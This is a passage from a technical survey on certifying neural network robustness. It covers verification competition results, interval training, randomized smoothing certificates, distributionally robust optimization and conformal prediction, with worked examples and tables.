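Parameter count does not reliably predict how hard a network is to verify, as the last two rows of the table show. The image classifier VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems on it. The problems ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all 150,528 input values. If only one pixel can change, most of the ReLUs receive almost the same input and stay on or off, so the verifier has few cases to split. Eighteen problems of such uneven difficulty are too few to estimate how robust VGG-16 is on photographs in general.

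Transformers are harder to verify because they multiply quantities together and use the softmax function, and verifiers need looser bounds for these operations than for ReLUs. The two competition models have two or three layers, compared with 12 in standard small vision transformers. Without an attack, they correctly classify only 59.8% and 62.2% of CIFAR-10 images, and the verifiers only had to cover pixel changes of up to 1/255. ViT-Base, a common full-size model, has about 86 million parameters, more than a thousand times as many as the competition models.

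The transformer benchmark excludes every image on which a long PGD attack succeeded and every image for which a basic CROWN-like method already gave a proof. The 62% is therefore the share of the remaining, intermediate cases solved within 100 seconds, not the share of all images on which the models are robust. A verifier called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. But Ladner and colleagues warn that the set can hardly expose a false proof, because the known adversarial examples were removed. ACT incurred ten penalties on other benchmarks, so its perfect score needs an independent check before anyone relies on it.

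Randomized smoothing can certify larger networks, but its certificates are statistical.

### Training networks for verification

Engineers can make verification easier by including the bounds in training. Adversarial training uses the loss on the worst input an attack finds. Interval training instead calculates a lower bound on the correct class's score and upper bounds on the other classes' scores, and uses the loss for that combination. This loss is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so making it small both makes the network robust and proves that it is.

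The cost is that interval training also penalises networks that are robust but hard to bound. At ε = 0.3, it would penalise the small network above for a margin of −0.2, though the true minimum is 0.4. A network that computed 2x₂ directly would have the same margin near the point (1, 0.5), and for that network the interval bound is exact. Training therefore favours simple functions that intervals can follow, and these may fit real images less well. MTL-IBP, a recent method, softens the penalty by mixing the two losses with a weight w:

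L = (1 − w) · L_attack + w · L_interval

Ladner and colleagues list six networks trained this way, which their developer describes as state of the art. α,β-CROWN then tried to verify each network on 10,000 test images, with up to 1,000 seconds for each image:

| Dataset and pixel limit | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
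| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 66.0% at a perturbation limit of 2/255 and 35.5% at 8/255. Yin and colleagues' ordinary network has 96.3% clean accuracy, and the certified models fall short of that by about 13 points at the smaller limit and 39 at the larger. The leading RobustBench model has 93.7% clean accuracy, but failed attacks are the only evidence for its robustness at 8/255. An assessor who insists on proof at that limit therefore has to accept a model that misclassifies four in ten ordinary images. For most uses that would be a bad choice, since the system will mostly receive ordinary images.

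Because the verifier ran out of time on some test images, the true worst-case accuracy at 2/255 is known only to within a range: 66.0% to 72.6% for the standard network and 60.3% to 74.6% for the wide one. The wide network may well be more robust, but nobody can tell until a verifier decides the remaining images.

### Wrong proofs and rounding errors

Verifiers are complicated programs and contain bugs. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 entries were penalised for wrong results or missing counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties and nnenum had 58. Agate, an early prototype, had 955, which its developer attributes partly to a late bug that corrupted its counterexamples. A false counterexample does little harm, because anyone can expose it by running the network on it. A false proof is harder to catch, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can refute the proof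 only if another verifier finds a counterexample.

SoundnessBench tests verifiers on networks with hidden counterexamples that attacks such as PGD are unlikely to find. In 2026, α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples to 45 of the benchmark's 60 problems, while SuperSimple, which relies on PGD, found none. α,β-CROWN still incurred its only penalty of the main competition on this benchmark.

Rounding is a more basic difficulty. Most proofs are about a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but the deployed network rounds after every step. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (1 + 10⁸) − 10⁸ gives 0, while 1 + (10⁸ − 10⁸) gives 1. Different processors add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs on different hardware. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another.

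The organisers of the 2025 neural network verification competition scored it twice, once strictly and once accepting counterexamples that missed the exact conditions by up to 10⁻⁶. With the tolerance, 382 of SobolBox's reported proofs counted as errors, along with 19 of NNV's, 18 of CORA's, 12 of NeuralSAT's and 2 of PyRAT's. SobolBox infers its "proofs" from samples, and its developer calls them unsound. The other verifiers may have been right about the exact property, since a tolerance makes the property stricter. In 2026 the organisers changed the rule so that a counterexample that is valid only with the tolerance can earn points but cannot refute another verifier's proof.

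An error of 10⁻⁶ matters to an assessor only if the margin is about that small. One remedy is to require a margin larger than zero, and another is to use a verifier that allows for rounding. PyRAT's developers say it does this on an ordinary processor, although their 2026 competition entry ran on a machine with a GPU. The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can check, so that users need to trust only the checker.

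### Controllers that act repeatedly

The proofs so far concern a single calculation by the network, but a controller acts many times, and each action changes its next input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, call questions about a single calculation open-loop and questions about repeated action closed-loop. An open-loop proof that each advisory is reasonable does not rule out a sequence of advisories that ends in a collision.

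To verify a closed loop, a verifier starts with a set of possible states of the vehicle and bounds the controller's possible outputs for that set. It then uses the equations of motion to enclose every state the vehicle could reach by the next control step, and repeats the process. The safety property holds if no enclosure touches an unsafe state. But the errors compound. If each step made the enclosure 5% too wide, after 50 steps it would be more than 11 times as wide as it should be.

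One of the 12 benchmarks in the report has 50 steps and models a car with neural cruise control following another car at 30 metres per second, 79 to 100 metres behind. The car in front starts to brake, and the verifier has to show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance travelled in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at the initial speed. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons, which is tiny compared with image classifiers. It receives the distance and speeds as numbers, so the proof assumes that another component has measured them correctly.

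Another benchmark is based on a vertical collision-avoidance system. Nine small networks, one for each possible previous advisory, advise the pilot once per second whether to climb or descend. The verifier must also account for different pilot responses. But the benchmark assumes that the other aircraft flies level in a straight line, so a proof would not cover one that turns or climbs.

The timing of the controller can also differ between the real system and the model. The real controllers in these benchmarks hold each command until the next step, but immrax, one of the four competing verifiers, cannot represent this and assumes that the controller responds continuously. Its proofs are valid for that idealised controller and may not hold for one that reacts ten times a second.

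A different approach can cover unlimited time. Engineers train a second network to compute a quantity V, similar to energy, and the verifier checks that V falls after one step from every state in a region. If it does, the system must settle towards its target. In 2026 α,β-CROWN decided all 80 such problems for a model of a small drone, proving 68 and finding counterexamples to 12. The model is itself a network trained to approximate the drone's true equations of motion, so the proofs apply to the real drone only as far as the approximation is accurate.

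### The specification gap

A proof covers only the inputs in its specification. This is a minor limitation for ACAS Xu, whose specifications describe ranges of distance and speed, but a serious one for perception. Thick fog changes the pixels of a photograph by far more than a specification limited to 8/255 pixel changes allows. The network may still classify the foggy photograph correctly, but the proof gives no reason to expect this.

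Certified accuracy on a test set does not transfer to data from other sources. Each certificate covers only one test image and small changes to it. The 66.0% for CIFAR-10 was measured on 10,000 images, so allowing for sampling error, the figure for new images from the same source should be between about 65% and 67%. The test result sets no such range for images from another source. A verifier can also certify new images while the system is in service, but its speed limits how many it can check, and it cannot determine whether the network's answer is correct.

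Researchers have tried to specify more realistic changes, such as camera movement in one VNN-COMP benchmark. The benchmark gives the range of each pixel value as the camera moves, and verifiers check whether the network's answer stays correct for every combination of values within those ranges. Verifiers proved 93 of the 100 cases, but the camera typically moves only a hundredth of a millimetre or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than the vibration of any vehicle would move it.

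Another approach attaches a generator, a network that produces altered images, to the front of the classifier. The verifier checks the classifier across a range of the generator's settings, which might correspond to the slant of a handwritten digit. This allows large, natural-looking changes with few inputs, and the best verifiers decided all 72 problems of this kind. But the proof covers only images the generator can produce. A generator trained on light fog might never produce thick fog, and no verifier can detect that omission.

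The sentence classifiers have a similar problem. They are meant to recognise, for example, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The designers reworded each sentence in many ways, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and took the smallest box containing them all. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 662 of the 1,080 boxes, but some may be harmless because a point in a box need not correspond to any sentence. A new rewording can also fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

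Nobody can write a formal specification for recognizing a new kind of vehicle, such as a delivery robot that did not exist when engineers collected the training data, because nobody can define which arrays of pixels show the robot. Engineers can specify what the car should do once it detects an obstacle ahead and verify the controller against that specification, but they still have to rely on testing to check that the car detects obstacles correctly from pixels.

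## Certificates from randomized smoothing

Formal verification is rarely practical for large networks, but randomized smoothing can be used on them because it treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common answer. If the majority is large enough, no small change to the input can overturn it. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) worked out exactly how large a change a given majority can withstand. Earlier proofs had guaranteed robustness only to smaller changes.

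### The algorithm

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to give when Gaussian noise of scale σ is added to the input x. Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the algorithm estimates them:

1. Selection: run f on 100 noisy copies of x and note the most common class, A.
2. Estimation: run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many it assigns to A.
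3. Confidence bound: from that count, calculate a number p that is below the true probability of A with confidence 1 − α. Cohen and colleagues set α to 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return A with the radius R below. Otherwise abstain.

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The two sets of copies have to be separate, because using the same sample to choose a class and estimate its probability would bias the estimate upward. The full formula is (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), where q is an upper bound on the runner-up's probability. Setting q to 1 − p, its largest possible value, gives the simpler version.

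For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is 1.16. To reach that p, about 99,100 of the 100,000 noisy copies must receive the same label. The certificate covers every change with an l2 length below 1.16, such as changing 1,000 pixel values by 9/255 each.

### Why the answer cannot change within the radius

An attacker who moves x by δ also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. All the algorithm knows about f is that it returns A on at least a share p of the original cloud. The proof therefore looks for the f that fits this fact and loses the most votes when the cloud moves. By an argument from the theory of hypothesis tests, that f has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with A on the near side and another class on the far side. After the move, its share of votes for A is

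Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

In the example, a move of 1.0 cuts the share of votes from 99% to 63%, and a move of 1.16 cuts it to 50%. Any other f that starts with 99% keeps at least as large a share after the same move.

Ford and colleagues' formula for the nearest error gives the same distance, but only if the boundary is flat. For the smoothed classifier, a flat boundary is the worst case, so the radius holds for any f. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the radius can't be made larger without knowing more about f, because for any change to the input longer than R, some base classifier with the same vote shares would give a different answer after smoothing.

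### The ceiling set by sampling

Even if every copy agrees, a finite sample cannot show that the probability of A is 1. With n copies in full agreement, the lower bound p is α^(1/n). At 99.9% confidence this gives:

| Copies, all in agreement | Lower bound p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.81σ |
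| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 4.35σ |

Cohen and colleagues round the radius for 100,000 copies to 4σ, but reaching 4σ takes about 218,000 copies. Since extra copies help so little, the practical way to certify a larger radius is to add more noise, which also makes the image harder to classify.

### Results on ImageNet

Cohen and colleagues trained their ImageNet networks on noisy images because an ordinary network classifies them poorly. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues avoided this training by denoising each noisy copy before classifying it. They used a ready-made diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise, and a ready-made ordinary classifier. The theorem assumes nothing about f, so the certificate still holds when f is a denoiser followed by a classifier.

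A diffusion model normally removes noise in hundreds of small steps. Carlini and colleagues picked the step whose noise level matched σ and used the model's estimate of the clean image from that step alone. Using a single step was faster and gave more accurate classifications. They suspect that the repeated steps lose information about the original image, because each one adds a little new noise.

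Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, point out that the defence itself creates a covariate shift, because the denoiser's guess is never perfect and the classifier therefore receives images unlike its training data. They searched for the noise that made the denoiser's mistakes most harmful and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, instead trained a single network to represent clean and noisy versions of an image similarly, so that it needs no separate denoiser.

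These are the certified accuracies in per cent, each for the noise level that suits the radius best:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 | Images tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 | 500 |
| Best earlier result listed by Carlini and colleagues | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 | varies |
| Carlini and colleagues, 2022 | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 1,000 |
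| Lei and colleagues, 2025 | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | – | 500 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues, 2025 | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 | 100 |

The highest figures come from only 100 images, so a measured 74% is compatible with a true value from about 65% to 82%. The choice of classifier also matters a lot. The ready-made diffusion method scored 71.1% at radius 0.5 in its original tests, but with smaller classifiers it scored 62% in Hedayatnia and colleagues' tests and 61% in Lei and colleagues'. The fairest measure of Hedayatnia and colleagues' contribution is the comparison within their own paper, where training on ordinary random noise gave 68% and training on the most harmful noise gave 74%.

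Carlini and colleagues did worse than earlier methods at radius 3.0, probably in part because they used a smaller sample. They drew 10,000 noisy copies of each image, while Cohen and colleagues drew 100,000. At σ = 1, certifying a radius of 3.0 allows only 3 wrong votes in 10,000 (0.03%), compared with about 100 in 100,000 (0.1%).

### What smoothing costs

Certifying one ImageNet image took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds. On newer hardware, Lei and colleagues measured 80 seconds for the same kind of network and almost four minutes for the diffusion method with a tenth as many copies. A variant that denoises in several steps and takes extra votes needed 52 minutes. A smaller version of their own network needed 6 seconds with 10,000 copies and scored 62.6% at radius 0.5. Six seconds is a great improvement but still far too slow for a car's camera.

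Engineers can certify a test set in advance and use a smaller vote in service. Cohen and colleagues classified each image in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies. But the certificate applies to the ideal classifier g, and the smaller vote only estimates g's answer. To keep the chance of returning a different answer below 0.1%, the system abstains when the vote is close. It abstained on 12% of ordinary test images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can also bring the vote close to a tie with a change just inside the certified radius, forcing the system to abstain. Any system that uses smoothing therefore needs a safe response for when the classifier abstains.

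The certificate applies only to the smoothed model. If a developer certifies that model but deploys the base classifier to save time, the certificate does not cover the deployed system.

Noise also lowers ordinary accuracy. The classifier used by Carlini and colleagues scored 88.6% on clean ImageNet images without smoothing. With smoothing, it scored 82.8% in the version that did best at radius 0.5 and 60.0% in the version that did best at 2.0 and 3.0. Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, try to reduce this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed model chooses σ and certifies that the chosen value stays the same near the image. On ImageNet this gave 17.0% certified accuracy at radius 2.0, where a fixed σ of 0.5 gave none. The fixed σ was still slightly better at every smaller radius they list, and the dual method took 22.6 seconds to certify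 a CIFAR-10 image instead of 14.1.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy copies with a calculation based on one run of the network, and reports speed-ups of up to 494 times on small devices. The method treats most of the network as linear around the input, derives an approximate distribution of its answers, and samples from that. The confidence bound covers the sampling error but not the approximation error. The paper justifies the approximation for small noise, but at σ = 0.5 the noise on an ImageNet image has a typical length of 194. Until someone bounds the approximation error, an assessor should treat the result as an estimate of the radius, not a certificate.

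### Small changes to every pixel

Smoothing with Gaussian noise suits l2 limits but gives much weaker guarantees for l∞ limits. Changing all d values of an image by ε gives an l2 distance of ε√d, so a certified l2 radius of R gives a certified l∞ radius of only R/√d. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and √d is 388. To cover the l∞ limit of 4/255 used on RobustBench, R would have to be 6.1, about twice the largest radius in the table above. An l2 radius of 1.5 covers an l∞ limit of just under 1/255.

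CIFAR-10 images are smaller, so smoothing can compete with formal verification there at low pixel limits. A limit of 2/255 requires a radius of 0.43. Carlini and colleagues certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5 after some extra training, with a clean accuracy of 91.2%. The best verified network in the previous section had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and a clean accuracy of 83.5%, but without a classifier pretrained on a large extra image collection. A limit of 8/255 requires a radius of 1.74. Sun and colleagues certified 8.8% of images at radius 1.75, far below the 35.5% for formal verification.

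Other kinds of noise do not remove this dependence on dimension. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the l∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, where d is the input dimension. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) gives a similar limit for any smoothing method that uses only the probability of the correct class. Methods that use more information about the base classifier f could do better, but one of them was 100 times slower.

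Higher resolution can offset part of this loss. Cohen and colleagues note that larger images stay recognisable under more noise, so σ and R can grow with resolution. If an image becomes four times as wide and high without gaining detail, σ can grow by a factor of about four. But √d also grows by a factor of four, so the l∞ radius stays about the same.

### Rotations and other image transformations

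Smoothing can also cover changes that move many pixels a long way. In *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) add the noise to the parameter of a transformation, such as the angle of a rotation, and take a vote over randomly rotated copies. The same formula gives a radius in degrees. If σ is 10 degrees and p is 0.99, no rotation of less than 23 degrees changes the answer.

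The proof requires that rotating an image by 10 degrees and then by 5 gives the same result as rotating it by 15. This is true in geometry but not on a pixel grid, because each rotation has to interpolate and round the pixel values. Fischer and colleagues offer three ways to handle the difference, which lead to guarantees that are heuristic, hold for the data distribution, or hold for the individual image. An assessor who expects distribution shift needs a guarantee for the individual image, since a bound estimated on one hospital's scans may not hold for another's.

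*General Lipschitz* (2023) extends the method to certify combinations of transformations, provided each is "resolvable", meaning that applying it twice is the same as applying it once with a different setting. *GSmooth* (2022) extends it to more complex transformations that lack this property. These transformations resemble the changes in camera images during real use more closely than bounded changes to pixel values do. Like formal verification, however, the certificates cover only the changes that engineers specify in advance.

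### Whether a certificate that can fail is acceptable evidence

A smoothing certificate may be false with probability up to α. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even an error rate below 0.1% makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses. They favour networks whose output can change only slowly with the input, which gives certificates without sampling error.

At α = 0.001 their objection is reasonable. A system that certified ten images a second could issue up to 36 false certificates an hour on average. But engineers can choose a much smaller α with only a small reduction in the certified radius. Keeping the chance of even one false certificate in an hour below one in a billion requires an α of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. When 100,000 copies all agree, this α lowers the largest radius from 3.81σ to 3.42σ. The calculation adds the chances for all 36,000 images, which is valid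 even if the failures are correlated. Sun and colleagues combine their two certificates in the same way, and have written their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them.

The bound assumes that the noise is random and independent of the input. If a system reuses the same noise, an attacker who knows it can search for an input on which the vote is misleading, and α no longer limits how often the search succeeds.

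With fresh noise and a suitable α, a statistical certificate is acceptable evidence for the narrow claim that no change within the radius alters the smoothed model's answer on a particular input. A false certificate does harm only if the input then changes, within the radius, in a way that alters the answer. Inputs without a useful certificate are a much bigger problem for a safety argument. In the best ImageNet result above, the model's answer was wrong or could not be certified at radius 0.5 for 26% of the images, which is 260 times the 0.1% to which Hu and colleagues object.

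## Guarantees that hold when the data distribution changes

A certificate for a single input stays valid when the data distribution changes, but certified accuracy is an average over a test set and can fall. In the braking example from the first section, it falls from 30% on the motorway distribution P to 12% on the residential distribution Q, because the three certified inputs are less common there. An assessor who expects the data to change needs a bound on the risk that holds for every distribution in a set.

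### Distributionally robust optimization

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimise the worst expected loss over all distributions near the training distribution:

min over θ of max over Q in U(P) of E_Q [ L(f_θ(x), y) ]

U(P), called the ambiguity set, contains P and every shifted distribution that the engineers want to cover. For a finished model, the inner maximum is a guarantee, because the risk under any Q in the set cannot exceed it. The guarantee depends on how engineers define the set, usually with Wasserstein distance, an f-divergence or groups.

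If we picture probability distributions as piles of sand, the Wasserstein distance W₁ between P and Q is the smallest average distance the sand must move to turn P into Q. A Wasserstein ball is the set of all distributions within a given distance of P. It can therefore include distributions with inputs that never occur under P, provided those inputs are close to ones that do.

An f-divergence instead compares the probabilities that P and Q give to the same inputs. One example is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, E_Q[log(q(x)/p(x))]. In the braking example it is 0.86, and no other distribution within that divergence of P has a higher error rate than Q's 0.64. But a distribution that gives any probability to 5.8, an input absent from P, has an infinite KL divergence from P. For this reason, Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*,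 consider divergences unsuitable for shifts to new kinds of input.

Group DRO minimises the loss on the worst of several known groups. Suppose a vision model has an error rate of 2% on daytime images, which make up 90% of the data, and 10% on night images. Its average error rate is 2.8%, but group DRO is designed to lower the 10%. For any mixture of day and night images, the error rate is at most that of the worse group, as long as the distribution of images within each group stays the same. This is often the easiest guarantee to explain to an assessor, but it does not cover snowy images if snow was not one of the groups.

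### Adversarial risk as a distributional worst case

The infinity-Wasserstein distance W_∞ between P and Q is the smallest ε for which someone can turn P into Q without moving any point by more than ε. Let U(P) contain every distribution within this distance of P whose points keep their labels when they move. Then the worst risk over the set is exactly the adversarial risk:

max over Q in U(P) of E_Q [ L(f(x), y) ] = E_P [ max L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε ] = R_ε(P)

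The left side cannot be larger than the right, because each point of any Q in the set came from a point x of P at most ε away, so its loss is no greater than the largest loss within ε of x. Averaging over all the points gives the inequality. The two sides are equal because moving every point of P to the most harmful input within ε produces a distribution in the set with risk R_ε(P). (Where the loss approaches its maximum without reaching it, inputs with losses arbitrarily close to the maximum serve the same purpose.) In the braking example, this is the shift to lower radar returns described earlier, with a risk of 0.50.

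Adversarial training is distributionally robust optimization (DRO) for one particular ambiguity set, the set of distributions the model must handle, and certified accuracy is a guarantee under shift. If 66% of images are certified to be classified correctly under pixel changes of up to 2/255, the model is at least 66% accurate on any distribution made by changing the images within that limit. The guarantee usually doesn't cover natural shifts, because they change some inputs by much more.

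A W₁ ball limits only the average move, so an opponent can leave most inputs alone and move others a long way. With an average move of 0.5 in the braking example, the worst risk rises from 0.50 to almost 0.70. Pushing the inputs 6.1 to 6.4 just below the model's threshold uses a fifth of the total movement allowed. The opponent uses the rest to move 8.0 down to just below 6 and 4.0 up to 6. The definition handles that last move badly, because a return of 6.0 means that there is an obstacle, but the point keeps its old label, "clear", so the calculation counts correct braking as an error. The assumption that labels stay fixed becomes less plausible as the moves get larger.

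### Certificates for an average amount of change

Aman Sinha, Hongseok Namkoong and John Duchi published a certificate for Wasserstein shifts in 2017. They replaced the limit on movement with a price γ. For each point, the opponent chooses the input x′ that gives the highest loss after paying for the squared distance:

φ_γ(x, y) = max over x′ of [ L(f(x′), y) − γ · d(x, x′)² ]

If the points of Q have moved by a mean squared distance of at most ρ and kept their labels, then

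E_Q [ L ] ≤ γρ + E_P [ φ_γ ]

The bound follows because, by the definition of φ_γ, the loss at each moved point is at most φ_γ plus γ times the squared distance, and the squared distances average at most ρ. It holds for every γ, so engineers can choose the γ that makes it smallest. Suppose the loss is x²/2 and x² averages 1, so the average loss is 0.5. For ρ = 0.01, the best γ is 5.5 and the bound is 0.605. This equals the worst-case average loss, which occurs when the opponent stretches every x by 10%.

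Computing φ_γ requires finding the global maximum, which an ordinary attack may miss. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi showed that if the loss is smooth and the penalty γ is large enough, the expression in brackets has only one peak, so gradient ascent finds it. In the example, any γ above 0.5 is enough. A deep network's loss can curve so sharply that γ must be very large, and the bound is then useful only for tiny shifts. ReLU networks have kinks, so they do not meet the smoothness condition.

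Kumar and colleagues avoid any assumption about the network by adding random noise to its inputs, as randomized smoothing does. Their model, however, classifies just one noisy copy of each input instead of taking a vote. Let h̄(x, y) be the probability that it answers correctly on x. For Gaussian noise of scale σ, moving x by a distance t changes this probability by at most

ψ(t) = 2Φ(t/2σ) − 1

because ψ(t) is the largest difference that the move can make to the probability of any event, including a correct answer. The curve of ψ flattens as t grows, so the average of ψ over many moves is never more than ψ of the average move. A shift with an average move of ε therefore lowers accuracy by at most ψ(ε). These are the largest possible falls, in percentage points:

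| Average l2 move ε | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.25 | 19.7 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 38.3 | 19.7 |
| 1.0 | 68.3 | 38.3 |
| 1.74 | 91.8 | 61.6 |

The last row corresponds to changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255. Thick fog changes an image more than that, so the bound is practically useless for fog when distance is measured in pixel values.

Kumar and colleagues made further progress by measuring distance in a transformation's settings. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue channels by chosen powers of two, then rescales the image to full brightness. Doubling red and halving green is a shift of length √2, however many pixels it changes. They trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 images with random colour, hue, brightness and saturation changes, and certified the networks' accuracy under each kind of shift. One certificate for the whole distribution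 took about 25 seconds, using 100,000 samples at 99.9% confidence. For small shifts, the certified accuracy was fairly close to the measured accuracy under random shifts of the network trained with random changes.

The best result for colour came from a different design, in which the model uses one randomly chosen colour channel. Its certified accuracy was 87.1% for colour shifts of any size, probably because multiplying a single channel by any factor makes no difference once the channel is rescaled to full brightness. Building in such an invariance is better than relying on a bound that weakens as the shift grows, but engineers can do it only for changes they can write down exactly. The colour formula omits the changes in shadows and reflections that a real lamp also causes.

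Kumar and colleagues' certificate also covers attacks, including those that concentrate changes on the most vulnerable images. If an attacker changes 20% of images by 0.5 each and leaves the rest alone, the average change is only 0.1. Certified accuracy under such attacks was well above the accuracy of an undefended network when they attacked it.

This certificate has two limits. First, it concerns accuracy over many inputs, so it gives no assurance about any particular answer, and the model may even classify the same image differently on two occasions. Second, it does not cover label shift, which is any change in how common the labels are, such as when a model is moved to a hospital where the disease is more common. Kumar and colleagues set the distance between points with different labels to infinity, so if 40% of the inputs are "clear" in P and 16% in Q, as in the braking example, Q lies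 outside every ball.

### Why a small shift can still be harmful

Without a limit on the model's sensitivity, a tiny shift in the data distribution can change the risk from 0 to 1. Suppose the distribution P puts all its weight on the input 0 and Q puts all its weight on ρ, with 0 as the correct output in both cases. The model outputs 0 for inputs below ρ/2 and 1 for inputs above it. It is always right under P and always wrong under Q, although the distributions are only ρ apart and ρ can be arbitrarily small. Gokavarapu and colleagues make the same claim, but their proof changes every correct label between P and Q, so it demonstrates concept shift instead.

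Their remedy is to multiply the size of the shift by a bound on sensitivity:

R(Q) ≤ R(P) + ρ · L_ℓ · L_f

Here ρ limits the W₁ distance between the inputs, L_f is the fastest rate at which the model's output can change with its input, and L_ℓ is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with that output. A formal verifier can supply L_f. For a linear model with a slope of 3, a loss with L_ℓ = 1 and a shift of 0.02, the risk rises by at most 0.06. For deep networks, the provable value of L_f is often so large that the bound exceeds the largest possible loss. Counting errors directly also makes the bound useless, because a classifier's answer jumps at its decision boundary and L_f is then infinite. The noise in Kumar and colleagues' method solves this problem by turning the jump into a gradual change in the probability of a correct answer.

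Gokavarapu and colleagues state their theorem for any covariate shift, but that condition is too weak to guarantee their bound. For example, suppose a model always answers 0, while the correct answer is 0 below ½ and 1 above it. Moving the inputs from just below ½ to just above it is a covariate shift, since the labelling rule has not changed. The model's sensitivity is zero, so the theorem implies that the risk cannot rise, but it rises from 0 to 1. The bound holds if every point keeps its label as it moves. This is a serious restriction for safety, because a small physical change can alter the correct answer at the boundary between "obstacle" and "clear".

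### How wide to make the ambiguity set

A larger ambiguity set covers more shifts but makes the model more conservative on all of them. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that most earlier theory could not describe this trade-off because it usually let the set's radius shrink to zero as the training data grew, which protects against sampling error but not against a lasting shift. They instead bound the excess loss, which is how much the model's loss in the target environment exceeds that of the best possible model there.

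If the target is a Wasserstein distance D from the source and the set has radius r, two parts of the bound depend on r. The first is L · (D − r), where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. It accounts for the part of the shift that the set doesn't cover, and is zero once r reaches D. The second is a penalty for caution, which grows with r but never exceeds L · r. For r up to D, the two parts therefore add up to at most L · D, the corresponding term for ordinary training. Beyond D, widening the set can only increase the penalty.

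Li and colleagues compare DRO with robust satisficing, in which the user sets a tolerable loss on the training data instead of a radius. The method then finds the model whose loss rises most slowly above that level as the distribution moves away from the training data. In their example, the loss is |1 − xz|, where x is the decision and z is the data, and z is always 1 in training. Ordinary training and DRO with any radius below 1 both give x = 1, while robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.2 gives x = 0.8. If z rises to 1.5, the loss is 0.5 for x = 1 and 0.2 for x = 0.8. If z falls to 0.5, x = 1 does better, with a loss of 0.5 compared with 0.6 for x = 0.8.

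In this example, caution in the right direction improves the model's performance. More generally, Li and colleagues find that DRO does better when engineers know the size of the shift but not its direction, while robust satisficing can do better when they know the direction but considerably underestimate the size. Their experiments are about ordering stock, where a manager may well know that demand will rise. Developers of a perception system seldom know as much about how its images will change.

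### Conformal prediction

The methods so far try to limit the harm from a shift. Conformal prediction attaches a guarantee to an existing model by letting it return a set of possible answers. The user chooses an error rate α, and the standard procedure is:

1. Take n calibration examples that played no part in training, and give each a score s(x, y) that is high when the correct label y looks unlikely to the model.
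2. Sort the scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
3. For a new input, return every label whose score is at most q.

The returned set contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − α. With 99 calibration examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th-lowest score. When the new example's score is ranked together with the calibration scores, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. This argument works for any model, but a poor model returns large sets.

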